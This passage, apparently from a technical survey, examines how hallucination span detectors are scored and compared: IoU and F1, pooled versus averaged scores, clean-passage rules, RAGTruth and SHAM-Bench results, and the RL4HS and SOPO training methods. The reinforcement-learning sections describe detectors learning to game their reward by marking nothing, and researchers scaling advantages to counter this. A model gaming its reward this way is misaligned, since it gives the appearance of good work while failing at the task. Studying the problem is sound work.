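With an IoU of 0.11, F1 is 0.22/1.11 = 0.20, as in the Apollo example. On any single passage, the detector with the higher IoU always has the higher F1.

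This stops being true once the evaluator averages over passages. Take two detectors and two passages:

| | IoU on each passage | Average IoU | F1 on each passage | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 1 and 0 | 0.50 |
| Detector B | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.57 and 0.57 | 0.57 |

Detector A scores higher on IoU, and detector B scores higher on F1. Converting IoU to F1 raises values between 0 and 1 but leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so average F1 favours a detector that finds part of every error over one that finds some errors exactly and misses others.

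F1 and IoU are guaranteed to produce similar rankings for one passage or for pooled characters, because each can be calculated from the other. Huang and Lane argue for this reason that the two metrics should produce similar rankings, but the guarantee does not cover the averages that their benchmark reports. A published average IoU also cannot be converted to an average F1, or the reverse. In Belikova and Rykov's majority column, the average IoU of 0.561 would convert to an F1 of 0.72, but the actual average F1 was 0.653.

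### Pooled scores, averages and clean passages

A pooled score adds up the marked, gold and shared characters over the whole test set and applies the formula once. A per-example average applies it to each passage and takes the mean. Belikova and Rykov calculated both. When they moved from the majority reference to the wider one, the per-example average IoU fell from 0.561 to 0.462, but the pooled IoU barely changed, from 0.455 to 0.461.

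Pooling gives passages with long errors more weight. An invented paragraph of 400 characters counts as much as 200 wrong two-digit ages. Averaging the passages' scores gives each passage the same weight, but it needs a rule for passages without errors. If the detector marks nothing in such a passage, F1 is 0/0, and the evaluator can count it as 1, count it as 0 or leave the passage out.

Suppose a test set has 100 passages, of which 80 are clean and 20 each contain one error of 20 characters. A silent detector marks nothing. A cautious detector marks half of the errors perfectly and nothing else. An eager detector marks every error perfectly but also marks five characters in each of 40 clean passages:

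| Detector | Pooled F1 | Average, correct silence counts as 1 | Average, clean passages left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Eager | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The eager detector has the highest pooled score because it marks only 200 wrong characters alongside 400 right ones. When detectors get full credit for marking nothing in a clean passage, it scores below one that never marks anything, because a single marked character in a clean passage lowers that passage's score from 1 to 0. If the evaluator leaves clean passages out, the eager detector's 40 false alarms don't affect its score.

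None of these rules is wrong. A reader who sees one answer at a time may well care more about false alarms on clean answers than about the total number of wrong characters. But if a detector gets full credit for marking nothing in a clean passage, its score depends heavily on the share of clean passages. The score then means little unless the evaluator also reports what a detector that never marks anything would get.

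The SHROOM-Visions baseline marks no spans. Its IoU score in English is 0.155, and 15.5% of the English answers are clean, so an item must get 1.0 only when both the prediction and the reference are empty. The written rule instead gives 1.0 to "items with empty predictions or references", which would give the baseline a perfect score if read literally. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* reports that the baseline averages 0.1854 over the four languages for both correlation and IoU. The two are equal because each is the share of clean answers.

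Much of a good-looking score can come from answers in which the annotators marked nothing. On the randomly sampled Chinese answers, a baseline that marks nothing had an IoU of 0.480 and the best entry had 0.579, while two entries scored below the baseline. On the Chinese answers that people had written with deliberate errors, the baseline had 0.048 and the best entry 0.575. The best scores are almost the same, but they exceed the baseline by 0.10 on the sampled answers and by 0.53 on those with deliberate errors. The detectors also left too many answers unmarked, 35% overall compared with 19% for the annotators. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that future evaluations should measure this separately.

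Omissions in *ToolHACE* cause a related problem because they have no gold spans. If an evaluator treats every answer without gold spans as clean, a detector that marks nothing gets full credit on an answer with an omission.

Rewarding a detector for marking nothing can also affect training. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, trained detectors by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and learns from those with higher rewards. The reward was 1 for correctly marking nothing and otherwise the character F1 of the answer. It is easier to earn the full reward by marking nothing than by finding the exact span, and the model increasingly marked nothing. Halving the weight of clean answers in training raised average recall from 47.3% to 51.2% and lowered precision from 64.9% to 62.9%.

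### RAGTruth scores of 0.87 and 0.54

On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, Huang and Lane report an F1 of 0.865 for a Llama-2-13B model trained on RAGTruth. Su and colleagues report 0.539 for a Qwen2.5-14B model they trained on the same data. Both test sets contain 875 answers. The difference in models is unlikely to explain such a large gap, since Qwen2.5 is the newer model.

The averaging rules explain the gap better. Su and colleagues say they use RAGTruth's dataset-level F1, which pools characters across all answers. Huang and Lane count tokens and call their scores averages. They don't state how they score examples without hallucinations, but they report an average F1 on them of 0.13 for Qwen3-4B without reasoning and 0.67 with it. These scores could be above zero only if a detector gets credit for correctly marking nothing. Their score for each task also equals the average of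 its datasets' scores weighted by number of examples, as it would if they averaged F1 over examples.

Su and colleagues count 715 clean answers among the 875. A detector that marks no spans would therefore score 0 on their metric and 715/875 = 0.817 on Huang and Lane's. Only the two detectors trained on RAGTruth beat 0.817 in SHAM-Bench. The best prompted detector scored 0.790, and GPT-5-mini with reasoning scored 0.603.

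A detector can score 0.87 while finding only about half of the hallucinated text. If it correctly marked nothing in 94% of the 715 clean answers and had an average F1 of 0.54 on the 160 answers with hallucinations, its average would be (0.94 × 715 + 0.54 × 160)/875 = 0.87. Other combinations would give the same average, so this example does not show how the Llama model actually behaved.

If the treatment of clean answers causes the gap, it should shrink where fewer answers are clean. The other parts of RAGTruth fit this:

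| Part of RAGTruth | Clean test answers | Llama-2-13B, Huang and Lane | Qwen2.5-14B, Su and colleagues | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 81.7% | 0.865 | 0.539 | 0.33 |
| Summaries | 77.3% | 0.835 | 0.527 | 0.31 |
| Business descriptions | 35.7% | 0.654 | 0.596 | 0.06 |

The business descriptions have the lowest score on one metric and the highest on the other. A reader who saw only one column could conclude that they are the hardest kind of text to check or the easiest, depending on the column.

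Results for similar detectors show the same pattern. Niu and colleagues' Llama-2-13B detector had a character F1 of 0.527 over all of RAGTruth, while a detector of the same design in SHAM-Bench averages about 0.78 over the three parts. Both later studies test GPT-5-mini, with different prompts. On question answering, it trails the trained model by 7 points in Su and colleagues' results and by 26 in Huang and Lane's. It marks too much (its precision is 37.9% and its recall 62.7% in Su and colleagues' test), and false alarms on clean answers lower the score much more under Huang and Lane's rule.

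The studies also differ in models, prompts and units, which probably accounts for some of the gap. A simple, direct test would be to score one detector's saved output both ways.

### What to report with a span score

A span score is hard to interpret unless the report also states:

- **The unit and the conversion to positions.** Su and colleagues' detector returns the wrong words as text, and a program then searches for them in the answer. In the Apollo passage, a search for "39" that stops at the first match would mark Armstrong's age even if the error were in Aldrin's.
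- **The reference.** If several people marked each passage, say whether the gold spans are those of a majority or of any annotator.
- **The matching rule.** Give the IoU threshold if there is one. If the detector returns probabilities, give the cut-off and say which data determined it.
- **The averaging rule at every level.** Huang and Lane's overall score gives six tasks equal weight. Llama-2-13B leads with 0.518, and LettuceDetect, a smaller detector also trained on RAGTruth, is third with 0.482. Weighting by the number of examples instead would put LettuceDetect first, at about 0.56 compared with 0.53.
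- **Clean passages.** State how many there are, what correct silence earns and what a silent detector would score. It is better still to give the F1 on passages with errors and the share of clean passages with a false alarm as two separate figures.
- **The uncertainty.** Su and colleagues' smaller model beats their larger one on question answering by 1.6 points, but the smaller model's score has a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Say how the interval was calculated, too. In SHROOM-Visions, the silent baseline's English IoU of 0.155 has a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.25. Ordinary resampling of 1,201 answers would give about 0.13 to 0.18, so the organisers may have used smaller or grouped samples, and their rankings may be more stable than they appear.

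Su and colleagues' Qwen2.5-14B model had a character F1 of 0.539, pooled over 875 answers, of which 715 had no marked errors. A detector that marked nothing would score 0.

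## Choosing a detector for small errors

Most span detectors read the source and the answer together and return the words that the source does not support. Some give every token a score, and others write out the unsupported words. Trained detectors do best on text like their training data. Prompted models need no labelled examples, but they often mark supported words as well.

### Token classifiers

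A token classifier gives each token of an answer a probability of being hallucinated. Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, built one from ModernBERT, an encoder. Encoders read a whole text at once and return numbers for each token instead of writing new text. LettuceDetect works in three steps:

1. A program joins the source, the question and the answer into one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens.
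2. The encoder reads the sequence and gives each answer token a probability.
3. The program keeps the tokens with a probability above 0.5 and merges neighbouring ones into spans.

Suppose a detector gives "Armstrong" in the Apollo passage a probability of 0.30, the comma after it 0.35, and "39" 0.92. At a threshold of 0.5, it marks only "39". At 0.25, it marks "Armstrong, 39", which has an IoU of 2/13 = 0.15 with the gold span. The threshold therefore affects where spans start and end as well as how many errors the detector finds.

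A detector whose input limit is shorter than the source may flag statements as hallucinated when the part that was cut off supports them. BERT, an older encoder, accepts at most 512 tokens, while RAGTruth examples average 801 tokens and reach 2,632.

LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's human labels. The large version, with 396 million parameters, has a character F1 of 58.9% on RAGTruth, compared with 52.7% for the Llama-2-13B model that Niu and colleagues trained. Kovács and Recski had to write their own scoring code, which could account for a small part of the gap. The detector's main advantage is speed. It processes 30 to 60 examples per second on one GPU, so a million answers would take about five to nine hours.

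The PsiloQA model has the same design but was trained on the induced errors that GPT-4o marked. Huang and Lane report that 96% of its training examples contain errors, so it marks too much text as wrong. On biographies, its average recall is 0.99, but its average precision is only 0.24.

Generated labels can still be useful for languages with no human-labelled data. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) describes classifiers for languages including Danish and Icelandic. A language model uses passages, questions and correct answers to produce wrong answers with labelled tokens. A small multilingual encoder then learns from these answers.

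### Matching each word to the source

Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, hide one token of the answer and use an encoder to find the source token that best fits the gap. If that match scores below 0.68, they count the hidden token as hallucinated. The matched token also shows readers where to look in the source. In one example, the method matched "found" in a summary to "located" in the article.

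They tested it on two of RAGTruth's three parts:

| Detector | Questions: precision | Questions: recall | Questions: F1 | Summaries: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence alignment | 40.9% | 82.7% | 54.8% | 40.3% |
| LettuceDetect-large | 66.9% | 62.1% | 64.4% | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to list errors | 45.0% | 35.6% | 39.8% | 47.6% |

The method's high recall on questions comes mainly from detecting baseless information. It found 76% of the characters in evident baseless information and 83% in subtle baseless information, but only 16% in evident conflicts and 18% in subtle ones. Conflicts make up about 7% of the hallucinated characters in the question-answering part and 34% in the summaries, which helps explain why recall on summaries is only 38%.

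The wrong age in the Apollo passage is a conflict. With "39" hidden, the "38" after Armstrong's name in the source would fit the gap very well, so the method would probably miss the error. It measures how well something in the source fits the gap, not whether it is the same word as the hidden one. Requiring the same word would flag the age, but it would also flag harmless paraphrases such as "found" for "located".

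One of the two researchers also checked 700 words by hand. Of the 588 words that the source supported, the method matched 77% to the exact evidence or to a relevant sentence. These matches could save a human reviewer time, but the method is slow because the encoder must process the source again for every token. A 130-word answer needs at least 130 passes, compared with one for LettuceDetect.

### Models that write out the wrong text

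Niu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B to read a source and an answer and list the hallucinated stretches, which a program then looks up in the answer. FAVA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by Mishra and colleagues, instead copies the whole answer and puts markers around the unsupported parts. The markers show which "39" is wrong in the Apollo passage, but copying a long answer takes time, and a copying error can shift the positions.

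*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents models trained to return the type of error, the wrong words and a corrected answer together. In one example, a user asks for three pre-trained language models and the answer lists BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF. TF-IDF is a formula for weighting words, so the detector marks it and suggests RoBERTa instead. The researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter version on about 90,000 generated examples. On their own test set, it achieved an average word-level F1 of 76.0% for locating the wrong words. This score covers only answers with errors, so it doesn't measure false alarms on error-free answers.

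Their models do worst when they have no source to read, which is often the case. The F1 was only 35.9% for recognising answers that misstated a fact the model was supposed to know. The model usually reported no hallucination in these answers, mainly because it did not know the fact, so finding evidence first is safer than relying on a small detector's memory.

### Prompted models

A prompt for span detection contains the question, the source, the answer, and an instruction to copy each unsupported span exactly or return an empty list. Reasoning before answering helps, at least in models trained to reason. In Huang and Lane's tests, it raised the overall F1 of Qwen3-4B from 0.298 to 0.442 and that of GPT-5-mini from 0.425 to 0.498. Su and colleagues found that asking older models to reason step by step did not help. Qwen2.5-7B stayed at about 16%, and Qwen2.5-14B fell from 29.4% to 27.3%.

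Huang and Lane also used a program to improve the prompts, with five examples per task. The overall scores barely changed. Olmo-3-7B-Think rose from 0.539 to 0.790 on questions with a source but fell from 0.495 to 0.360 on data-to-text. A detector that marked nothing would score about 0.817 and 0.357 on these two tasks under Huang and Lane's averaging rule, so the new prompt may mainly have made the model mark less.

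Several models can work together to find errors. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had one model propose spans and three others estimate the probability that each span was wrong. They kept a span if the estimates averaged at least 0.7, so they would drop one with estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, which average 0.67. The system ranked first in Arabic and Basque in the Mu-SHROOM competition, but sixth of 44 in English.

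The model that proposes the spans matters a good deal, because the other three models can only remove spans. In Italian, the IoU was 0.736 when GPT-4o proposed the spans and 0.484 when Qwen-2.5-Max did.

### Span F1 as a training reward

Su and colleagues' method, RL4HS, uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models to reason about an answer and then list the parts that are wrong. The model makes 16 attempts at each training example. The reward for each attempt is its character-level F1 score, or 1 if it correctly marks nothing.

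The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the attempts on the same example. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Here is an invented example with four attempts on a clean passage and four on the Apollo passage:

| Passage | What the attempt marks | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with scaling |
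|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing (two attempts) | 1.00 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| Clean | Something (two attempts) | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Apollo | Armstrong's "39" | 1.00 | +1.70 | +1.70 |
| Apollo | "Neil Armstrong, 39" | 0.20 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Apollo | Aldrin's "39" | 0.00 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| Apollo | Nothing | 0.00 | −0.73 | −0.73 |

The attempt that marks "Neil Armstrong, 39" finds the error but still gets a negative advantage because it marks too much. Over both passages, attempts that mark nothing have an average advantage of +0.42, and attempts that mark something average −0.25. The model can therefore improve its reward by marking less, even if it gets no better at finding errors.

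Reducing the reward for marking nothing on clean passages would not help under GRPO. If it were 0.5, the average and the standard deviation would also halve, and the advantages would still be +1 and −1. Su and colleagues instead multiply the advantages on clean examples by 0.5 after calculating them, which brings the averages in the invented example to +0.09 and −0.05. They also tried removing the division by the standard deviation and lowering the reward directly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the best F1 was 54.7% with that approach, 55.9% with scaled advantages and 54.2% with ordinary GRPO.

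The following results are averages over the three parts of RAGTruth:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 30.0% | 71.2% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 33.6% | 67.6% | 44.5% |
| o3, prompted | 43.2% | 63.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on labelled spans | 57.4% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL4HS | 62.9% | 51.2% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, RL4HS | 61.3% | 56.1% | 58.3% |

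GPT-5 marked more of the hallucinated text than the best trained model, but the annotators had accepted most of the text it marked. Some of this difference may arise because the trained models, unlike the prompted ones, could learn how RAGTruth's annotators treat empty fields and where they end a span. All of the prompted models date from 2025 or earlier.

Reinforcement learning made the model better at locating errors but not at judging whole answers. The 14-billion-parameter model had a whole-answer F1 of 78.0% with RL4HS and 77.9% with ordinary training on labelled spans. RL4HS also needed less data. With a third of the training set, it reached 57.3%, more than ordinary training reached with all of it.

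The written reasoning is not always reliable. In one example, a venue's record gave its Friday closing time as 23:00, and the answer correctly said 11 p.m. The trained model misread 23:00 as 9 p.m. and marked the answer's hours as an error.

### SOPO

*SOPO*, published in October 2026, adds hints during training. If the model makes a poor attempt, an 80-billion-parameter teacher model may generate a hint that identifies the first mistaken step and includes a question about it. The teacher's input includes the correct spans, but its instructions forbid revealing them. If the model had marked Aldrin's age in the Apollo passage, for example, the question might be "Which astronaut does the source describe as 39?"

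The model can make up to six attempts. Its reward is the average score over those attempts, less 20% for each extra attempt. For example, if it scores 0.2 on the first attempt and 1.0 on the second, its reward is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. This encourages the model to succeed without hints, which it doesn't get after training.

*SOPO* compares detectors by their pooled F1 over all of RAGTruth:

| Detector | Parameters | Pooled F1 |
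|---|---|---|
| RL4HS | 14 billion | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on example reasoning | 4 billion | 58.7% |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.4 billion | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, with Su and colleagues' scaling | 4 billion | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, SOPO | 4 billion | 63.3% |

LettuceDetect matches RL4HS overall with about a thirty-fifth of the parameters, but it does much better on questions (64.4% compared with 54.8%) and much worse on summaries (44.6% compared with 57.6%).

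SOPO beat Su and colleagues' scaling by an average of 3.6 points in ten test runs of each model, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 5.8. The interval does not account for variation from retraining. On four other benchmarks, the average lead ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 points, and on two of them the interval included zero. SOPO also takes about half the time of ordinary GRPO and uses 751 tokens per answer instead of 1,250.

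*SOPO* also reports a large gain on short errors, but this is weak evidence that hints help with small errors in particular. F1 rose from 0.309 with GRPO to 0.557 in one group of short spans, and that group covers only half a percent of the range of lengths, or at most 14 of the 2,700 test answers.

### SHAM-Bench

Results on RAGTruth do not show how a detector handles other text. SHAM-Bench, also from October 2026, has 6,461 examples in nine test sets, drawn from six existing datasets with human annotations. RAGTruth supplies 41% of the examples. Another 38% are translations and summaries from Zhou and colleagues' data, written by systems older than today's chatbots. The rest are newer summaries, biographies and answers to open questions. Where the original data had no source, Huang and Lane used GPT-5 to retrieve evidence.

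They tested seven detectors, five of which mark spans:

| Detector | Overall | Open questions | Questions with a source | Data-to-text | Biographies | Summaries | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth model | 0.518 | 0.367 | 0.865 | 0.654 | 0.354 | 0.469 | 0.398 |
| GPT-5-mini, reasoning | 0.498 | 0.402 | 0.603 | 0.528 | 0.525 | 0.495 | 0.435 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.482 | 0.324 | 0.833 | 0.614 | 0.198 | 0.541 | 0.382 |
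| FAVA | 0.381 | 0.319 | 0.696 | 0.243 | 0.244 | 0.376 | 0.411 |
| PsiloQA model | 0.239 | 0.338 | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.363 | 0.359 | 0.216 |

GPT-5-mini is the steadiest, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across tasks compared with 0.19 for the RAGTruth model and 0.21 for LettuceDetect. The contrast is clearer if the nine test sets are split by origin. These are plain averages of the published scores:

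| Detector | Three RAGTruth sets | Six other sets |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth model | 0.785 | 0.366 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.714 | 0.359 |
| FAVA | 0.566 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5-mini, reasoning | 0.557 | 0.461 |
| PsiloQA model | 0.071 | 0.353 |

The RAGTruth model scores higher than GPT-5-mini on all three RAGTruth sets but lower on five of the six others. One detector's scores on different sets are harder to compare, because a detector that marked nothing would average about 0.65 on the RAGTruth sets but score only about 0.09 on Zhou and colleagues' summaries, where 91% of the texts contain an error.

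This also casts doubt on one of Huang and Lane's explanations. They suggest that FAVA does well on RAGTruth's questions and summaries because these resemble its training data. But FAVA scores 0.695 on the questions and 0.761 on the summaries, while a detector that marks nothing would score 0.817 and 0.773. FAVA's scores may be high simply because it marks very little.

The other two detectors, MiniCheck and AlignScore, evaluate whole sentences. AlignScore compares each sentence with sections of the source and scores how well they agree. When Huang and Lane compared all seven detectors by sentence, GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 0.691. The RAGTruth model and LettuceDetect both had 0.638, MiniCheck had 0.632 and AlignScore had 0.595. AlignScore did especially badly on data-to-text (0.290), where the sources are structured records, probably because it had not learned to handle that format.

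Of the 10,066 gold spans, GPT-5-mini missed 2,524 completely. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort these:

| Category | Share of missed spans |
|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% |
| Claim broader or stronger than the source | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Information attached to the wrong source or subject | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

If all those labelling errors are real, about 1,600 gold spans should be removed, and GPT-5-mini overlapped about 89% of the rest. That figure is probably too high. No person checked GPT-5.4's verdicts, and a model from the same family as the detector may tend to accept the same statements. The error category is also broad, since it includes duplicate spans, fragments and "modest" inferences from the source. GPT-5.4 did not review the spans that the detector found or its false alarms, so the 64% does not apply to the labels as a whole.

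### Code and tool output

In *Beyond Document Grounding* (July 2026), Kovács, He and colleagues tested detectors on the material that coding agents work with. Their benchmark contains 74,285 new examples based on code fixes, developer tool output, scientific papers, software documentation and Wikipedia. About half contain errors that a language model inserted into correct answers. In one example, the answer calls a library function that does not exist, and the gold span covers only the function's name.

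They trained Qwen3.5-2B to list wrong text and its type, and a smaller encoder to classify tokens. They compared both with prompted models, including gpt-oss-120b, which has 120 billion parameters. The table gives character F1:

| Detector | Code | Tool output | Papers | Documentation | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3.5-2B | 0.602 | 0.719 | 0.749 | 0.866 | 0.817 |
| Trained encoder | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.579 | 0.751 | 0.708 |
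| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 0.177 | 0.331 | 0.602 | 0.666 | 0.658 |

The best prompted model on code, Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion parameters), scored only 0.216, even with a prompt written for code. It found 59% of the wrong characters, but only 13% of the characters it marked were actually wrong. A code fix has to contain new lines, and the prompted models often marked correct new lines as unsupported because those lines did not appear in the existing files. The models needed to check whether the new lines followed from the user's request and the existing code.

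Detectors that judge whole answers had the same problem. Kovács and colleagues report that MiniCheck had the highest F1 of four such systems, at 0.67. Its recall was 1.00 and its precision was 0.50, the same scores a detector would get by flagging every answer.

This is consistent with SHAM-Bench, where the prompted model did best on unfamiliar text, because the trained 2B model was working on familiar text. Its training and test examples came from different software projects but shared the same kinds of task and the same process for inserting errors. LettuceDetect-large, which was trained only on documents, fell to 0.172 on code, as SHAM-Bench would suggest. Both sets of results suggest that training helps most when the training data resemble the text to be checked. The code results also indicate that prompted models perform consistently only when "unsupported" has its usual meaning.

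The size of the 2B model's lead is less certain, because the detector may have learned some traces of the model that inserted the errors, and the comparison did not include the strongest closed models. On RAGTruth, where the errors are natural and people marked them, the same detector had a character F1 of 0.574, compared with 0.589 for LettuceDetect-large, a much smaller model from 2025.

### Which detector to try first

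An evaluator benefits most from having a few thousand labeled answers of the kind the detector will check. When Su and colleagues used only a third of RAGTruth, roughly 4,000 to 5,000 examples, the 14-billion-parameter model lost only two points of F1 with ordinary training. With fewer labels or more varied text, a prompted model is the better starting point.

None of these comparisons includes the leading models of late 2026, which may wrongly mark much less text than GPT-5 did. An evaluator should therefore test a current model alongside any trained detector on a few hundred hand-marked answers.

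| Labels available | Text and source | Try first | Cost per answer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of marked answers | Documents like those in the training data | Token classifier, such as LettuceDetect | Very low: one pass through a small model | Large drop on other kinds of text |
| Thousands of marked answers | As above, where exact boundaries matter | Small reasoning model trained with SOPO or RL4HS | Moderate: hundreds of tokens of reasoning | Learning to mark too little |
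| Thousands of marked answers | Documents, where most errors are additions and a person reviews each mark | Evidence alignment | Moderate: one pass per token | Misses about five in six contradictions |
| None | Documents of many kinds | Prompted reasoning model | High with a large model | Marks too much correct text |
| None | Code or tool output | Small model trained on inserted errors | Low to moderate | Learning traces of the insertion process |
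| None | Documents in a language without labelled data | Multilingual encoder trained on generated labels | Very low | Errors in the generated labels |
| None | No source supplied | Evidence search, then a prompted reasoning model | Highest: search and reasoning | Missing evidence makes true statements look wrong |

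## Converting between claim, span and whole-answer results

Marked spans can be converted to a whole-answer verdict, since an answer with at least one marked error fails. A whole-answer verdict doesn't show where the errors are, and treating the entire Apollo passage as one span would give a character IoU of about 0.01. Belikova and Rykov point out that going from an answer to its parts takes a further step, either splitting the answer into claims or locating the error.

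Converting span results to whole-answer results is the easier direction, but it still requires the detector's individual outputs, not just its published score. Suppose 20 answers each contain one error, and all the errors are the same length. One detector marks ten of the errors completely, another marks half of every error, and neither marks anything else. Both have a pooled character F1 of 0.67. If any marked text counts as flagging the whole answer, the first detector has a recall of 50% and the second has a recall of 100%.

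### Conversion rules

Suppose a detector gives the claim about Armstrong's age a score of 0.92 and every other claim in the Apollo passage a score below 0.4. Four conversions are in common use:

| Conversion | Result for the Apollo passage | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Any error fails the answer | Fail | The number, size and position of the errors |
| Share of the text marked | About 1% | How much each error matters |
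| Highest claim score | 0.92 | Whether other claims are doubtful too |
| Claims mapped back to words | Both ages, or the whole second sentence | The exact position |

Any-error rules are the most common. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) applies one to sentences, giving the whole answer the strictest label of any of its sentences. In the paper's example, a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg gets the battle's date and importance right but also mentions over 50,000 casualties, a figure missing from the source, so the whole answer counts as unfaithful. The sentence labels are also released, so other researchers can try a different rule.

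Classifying an answer as hallucinated only if it has at least one hallucinated span misses omissions. *ToolHACE* uses this definition, but 1,321 of the 6,354 hallucinated answers in its test set leave something out and have no span. Taken literally, the definition would count these answers, about a fifth of the total, as not hallucinated. The paper therefore reports omissions separately, and only for models that can name an error type without marking any text.

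The share of text marked as hallucinated works poorly as a threshold for passing or failing an answer. An evaluator who fails answers with more than 5% of their text marked would pass the Apollo passage, and a model could keep a longer error under the threshold by adding correct sentences around it.

Taking the highest claim score gives the same verdicts as the any-error rule at the same threshold, and it ranks the answers, which AUROC requires. Averaging several high scores is less sensitive to short errors. The system in *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* uses the mean of the five highest character probabilities to help decide whether to mark anything. If the two characters of "39" each had a probability of 0.92 and the next three highest probabilities were 0.10, the mean would be only 0.43. The system also deletes spans shorter than three characters, so it would drop "39" even after marking it.

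Mapping claims back to words is difficult because extractors rewrite them. The claim "Neil Armstrong was 39 when he landed on the Moon in July 1969" takes words from both sentences of the passage, where "39" appears twice. An extractor can avoid part of this problem by recording which words each claim came from. A simpler option is to map each claim to its sentence. Belikova and Rykov note that this makes detectors with different extractors easier to compare but locates errors less precisely. In this example, it would mark about 120 characters to flag the two in "39".

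### How false alarms add up

Under an any-error rule, every additional claim is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 20 true claims is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

It would therefore fail 64% of error-free answers of that length. The figure rises quickly with the number of claims:

| True claims in the answer | Error-free answers flagged |
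|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

If mistakes were independent, the detector would have to flag no more than 0.26% of true claims to flag only 5% of error-free answers with 20 claims. Real mistakes are rarely independent, because a detector that misreads one source may flag several claims in the same answer. This concentrates the false alarms in fewer answers. Without independence, a detector that flags 5% of true claims could flag anywhere from 5% to 100% of these answers, so an evaluator should measure the share directly on error-free answers of realistic length.

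Requiring two flagged claims reduces false alarms but misses more answers with a single error. Suppose the detector catches 80% of false claims. Among 20-claim answers with one false claim, the two-claim rule would flag 55%, compared with 92% under the any-error rule. Among error-free answers of the same length, it would flag 26% instead of 64%.

Real errors accumulate in the same way. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, 64% of answers with 20 claims contain an error, compared with 23% of those with five. A detector could do fairly well by flagging long answers without checking their content. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues found that simple rules based on answer length can rival complex detectors.

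### The effect of base rates

The base rate is the share of answers that contain an error. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity (another name for recall) of 80% and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it passes 90% of correct answers. Here is how the detector would do on 1,000 answers at two base rates:

| | Half the answers are wrong | 5% of the answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 400 of 500 | 40 of 50 |
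| Correct answers flagged | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
| Precision | 89% | 30% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89.5% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but at the lower base rate 70% of its warnings are false. It would need a specificity of 99.5% to keep its precision at 89% there. Its accuracy rises slightly, but a detector that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate.

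Lin and colleagues report the Matthews correlation coefficient for their peer-review data because one label is much more common than the other. The coefficient measures the correlation between verdicts and labels, using the counts of true and false positives and negatives. It is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for one that guesses. A detector that does well on other metrics only by favouring the common label gets a low coefficient, but the coefficient still changes with the base rate. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful to report, since a reader can combine them with the base rate of another set of answers to estimate the detector's precision on that set. This estimate assumes that errors in the other set are about as hard to detect.

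### What a detection benchmark should satisfy

Chen and colleagues propose seven properties for a detection benchmark:

1. The errors are natural.
2. People have verified the test labels.
3. The task involves long source texts, which are in common use but hard to check.
4. The training labels contain realistic mistakes, since most users cannot afford perfect ones.
5. The errors include both contradictions of the source and additions to it.
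6. Several models wrote the answers.
7. The answers cover several subject areas.

None of the 23 benchmarks Chen and colleagues reviewed had all seven. They built TRIVIA+ to fill the gap, with 3,224 answers by three models to questions from five existing datasets. The source texts average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 in RAGTruth's question-answering part, and the longest has 94,000. When checking the answers, a single trained annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time, so the team collected up to six votes per answer.

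They then compared detectors on several benchmarks. The following results are for HaluEval, whose errors a model made on request, and for RAGTruth's natural errors in question answering:

| Detector | F1, HaluEval | F1, RAGTruth | AUROC, HaluEval | AUROC, RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.815 | 0.825 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.906 | 0.586 |
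| Mistral-7B, trained on each dataset | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.999 | 0.871 |

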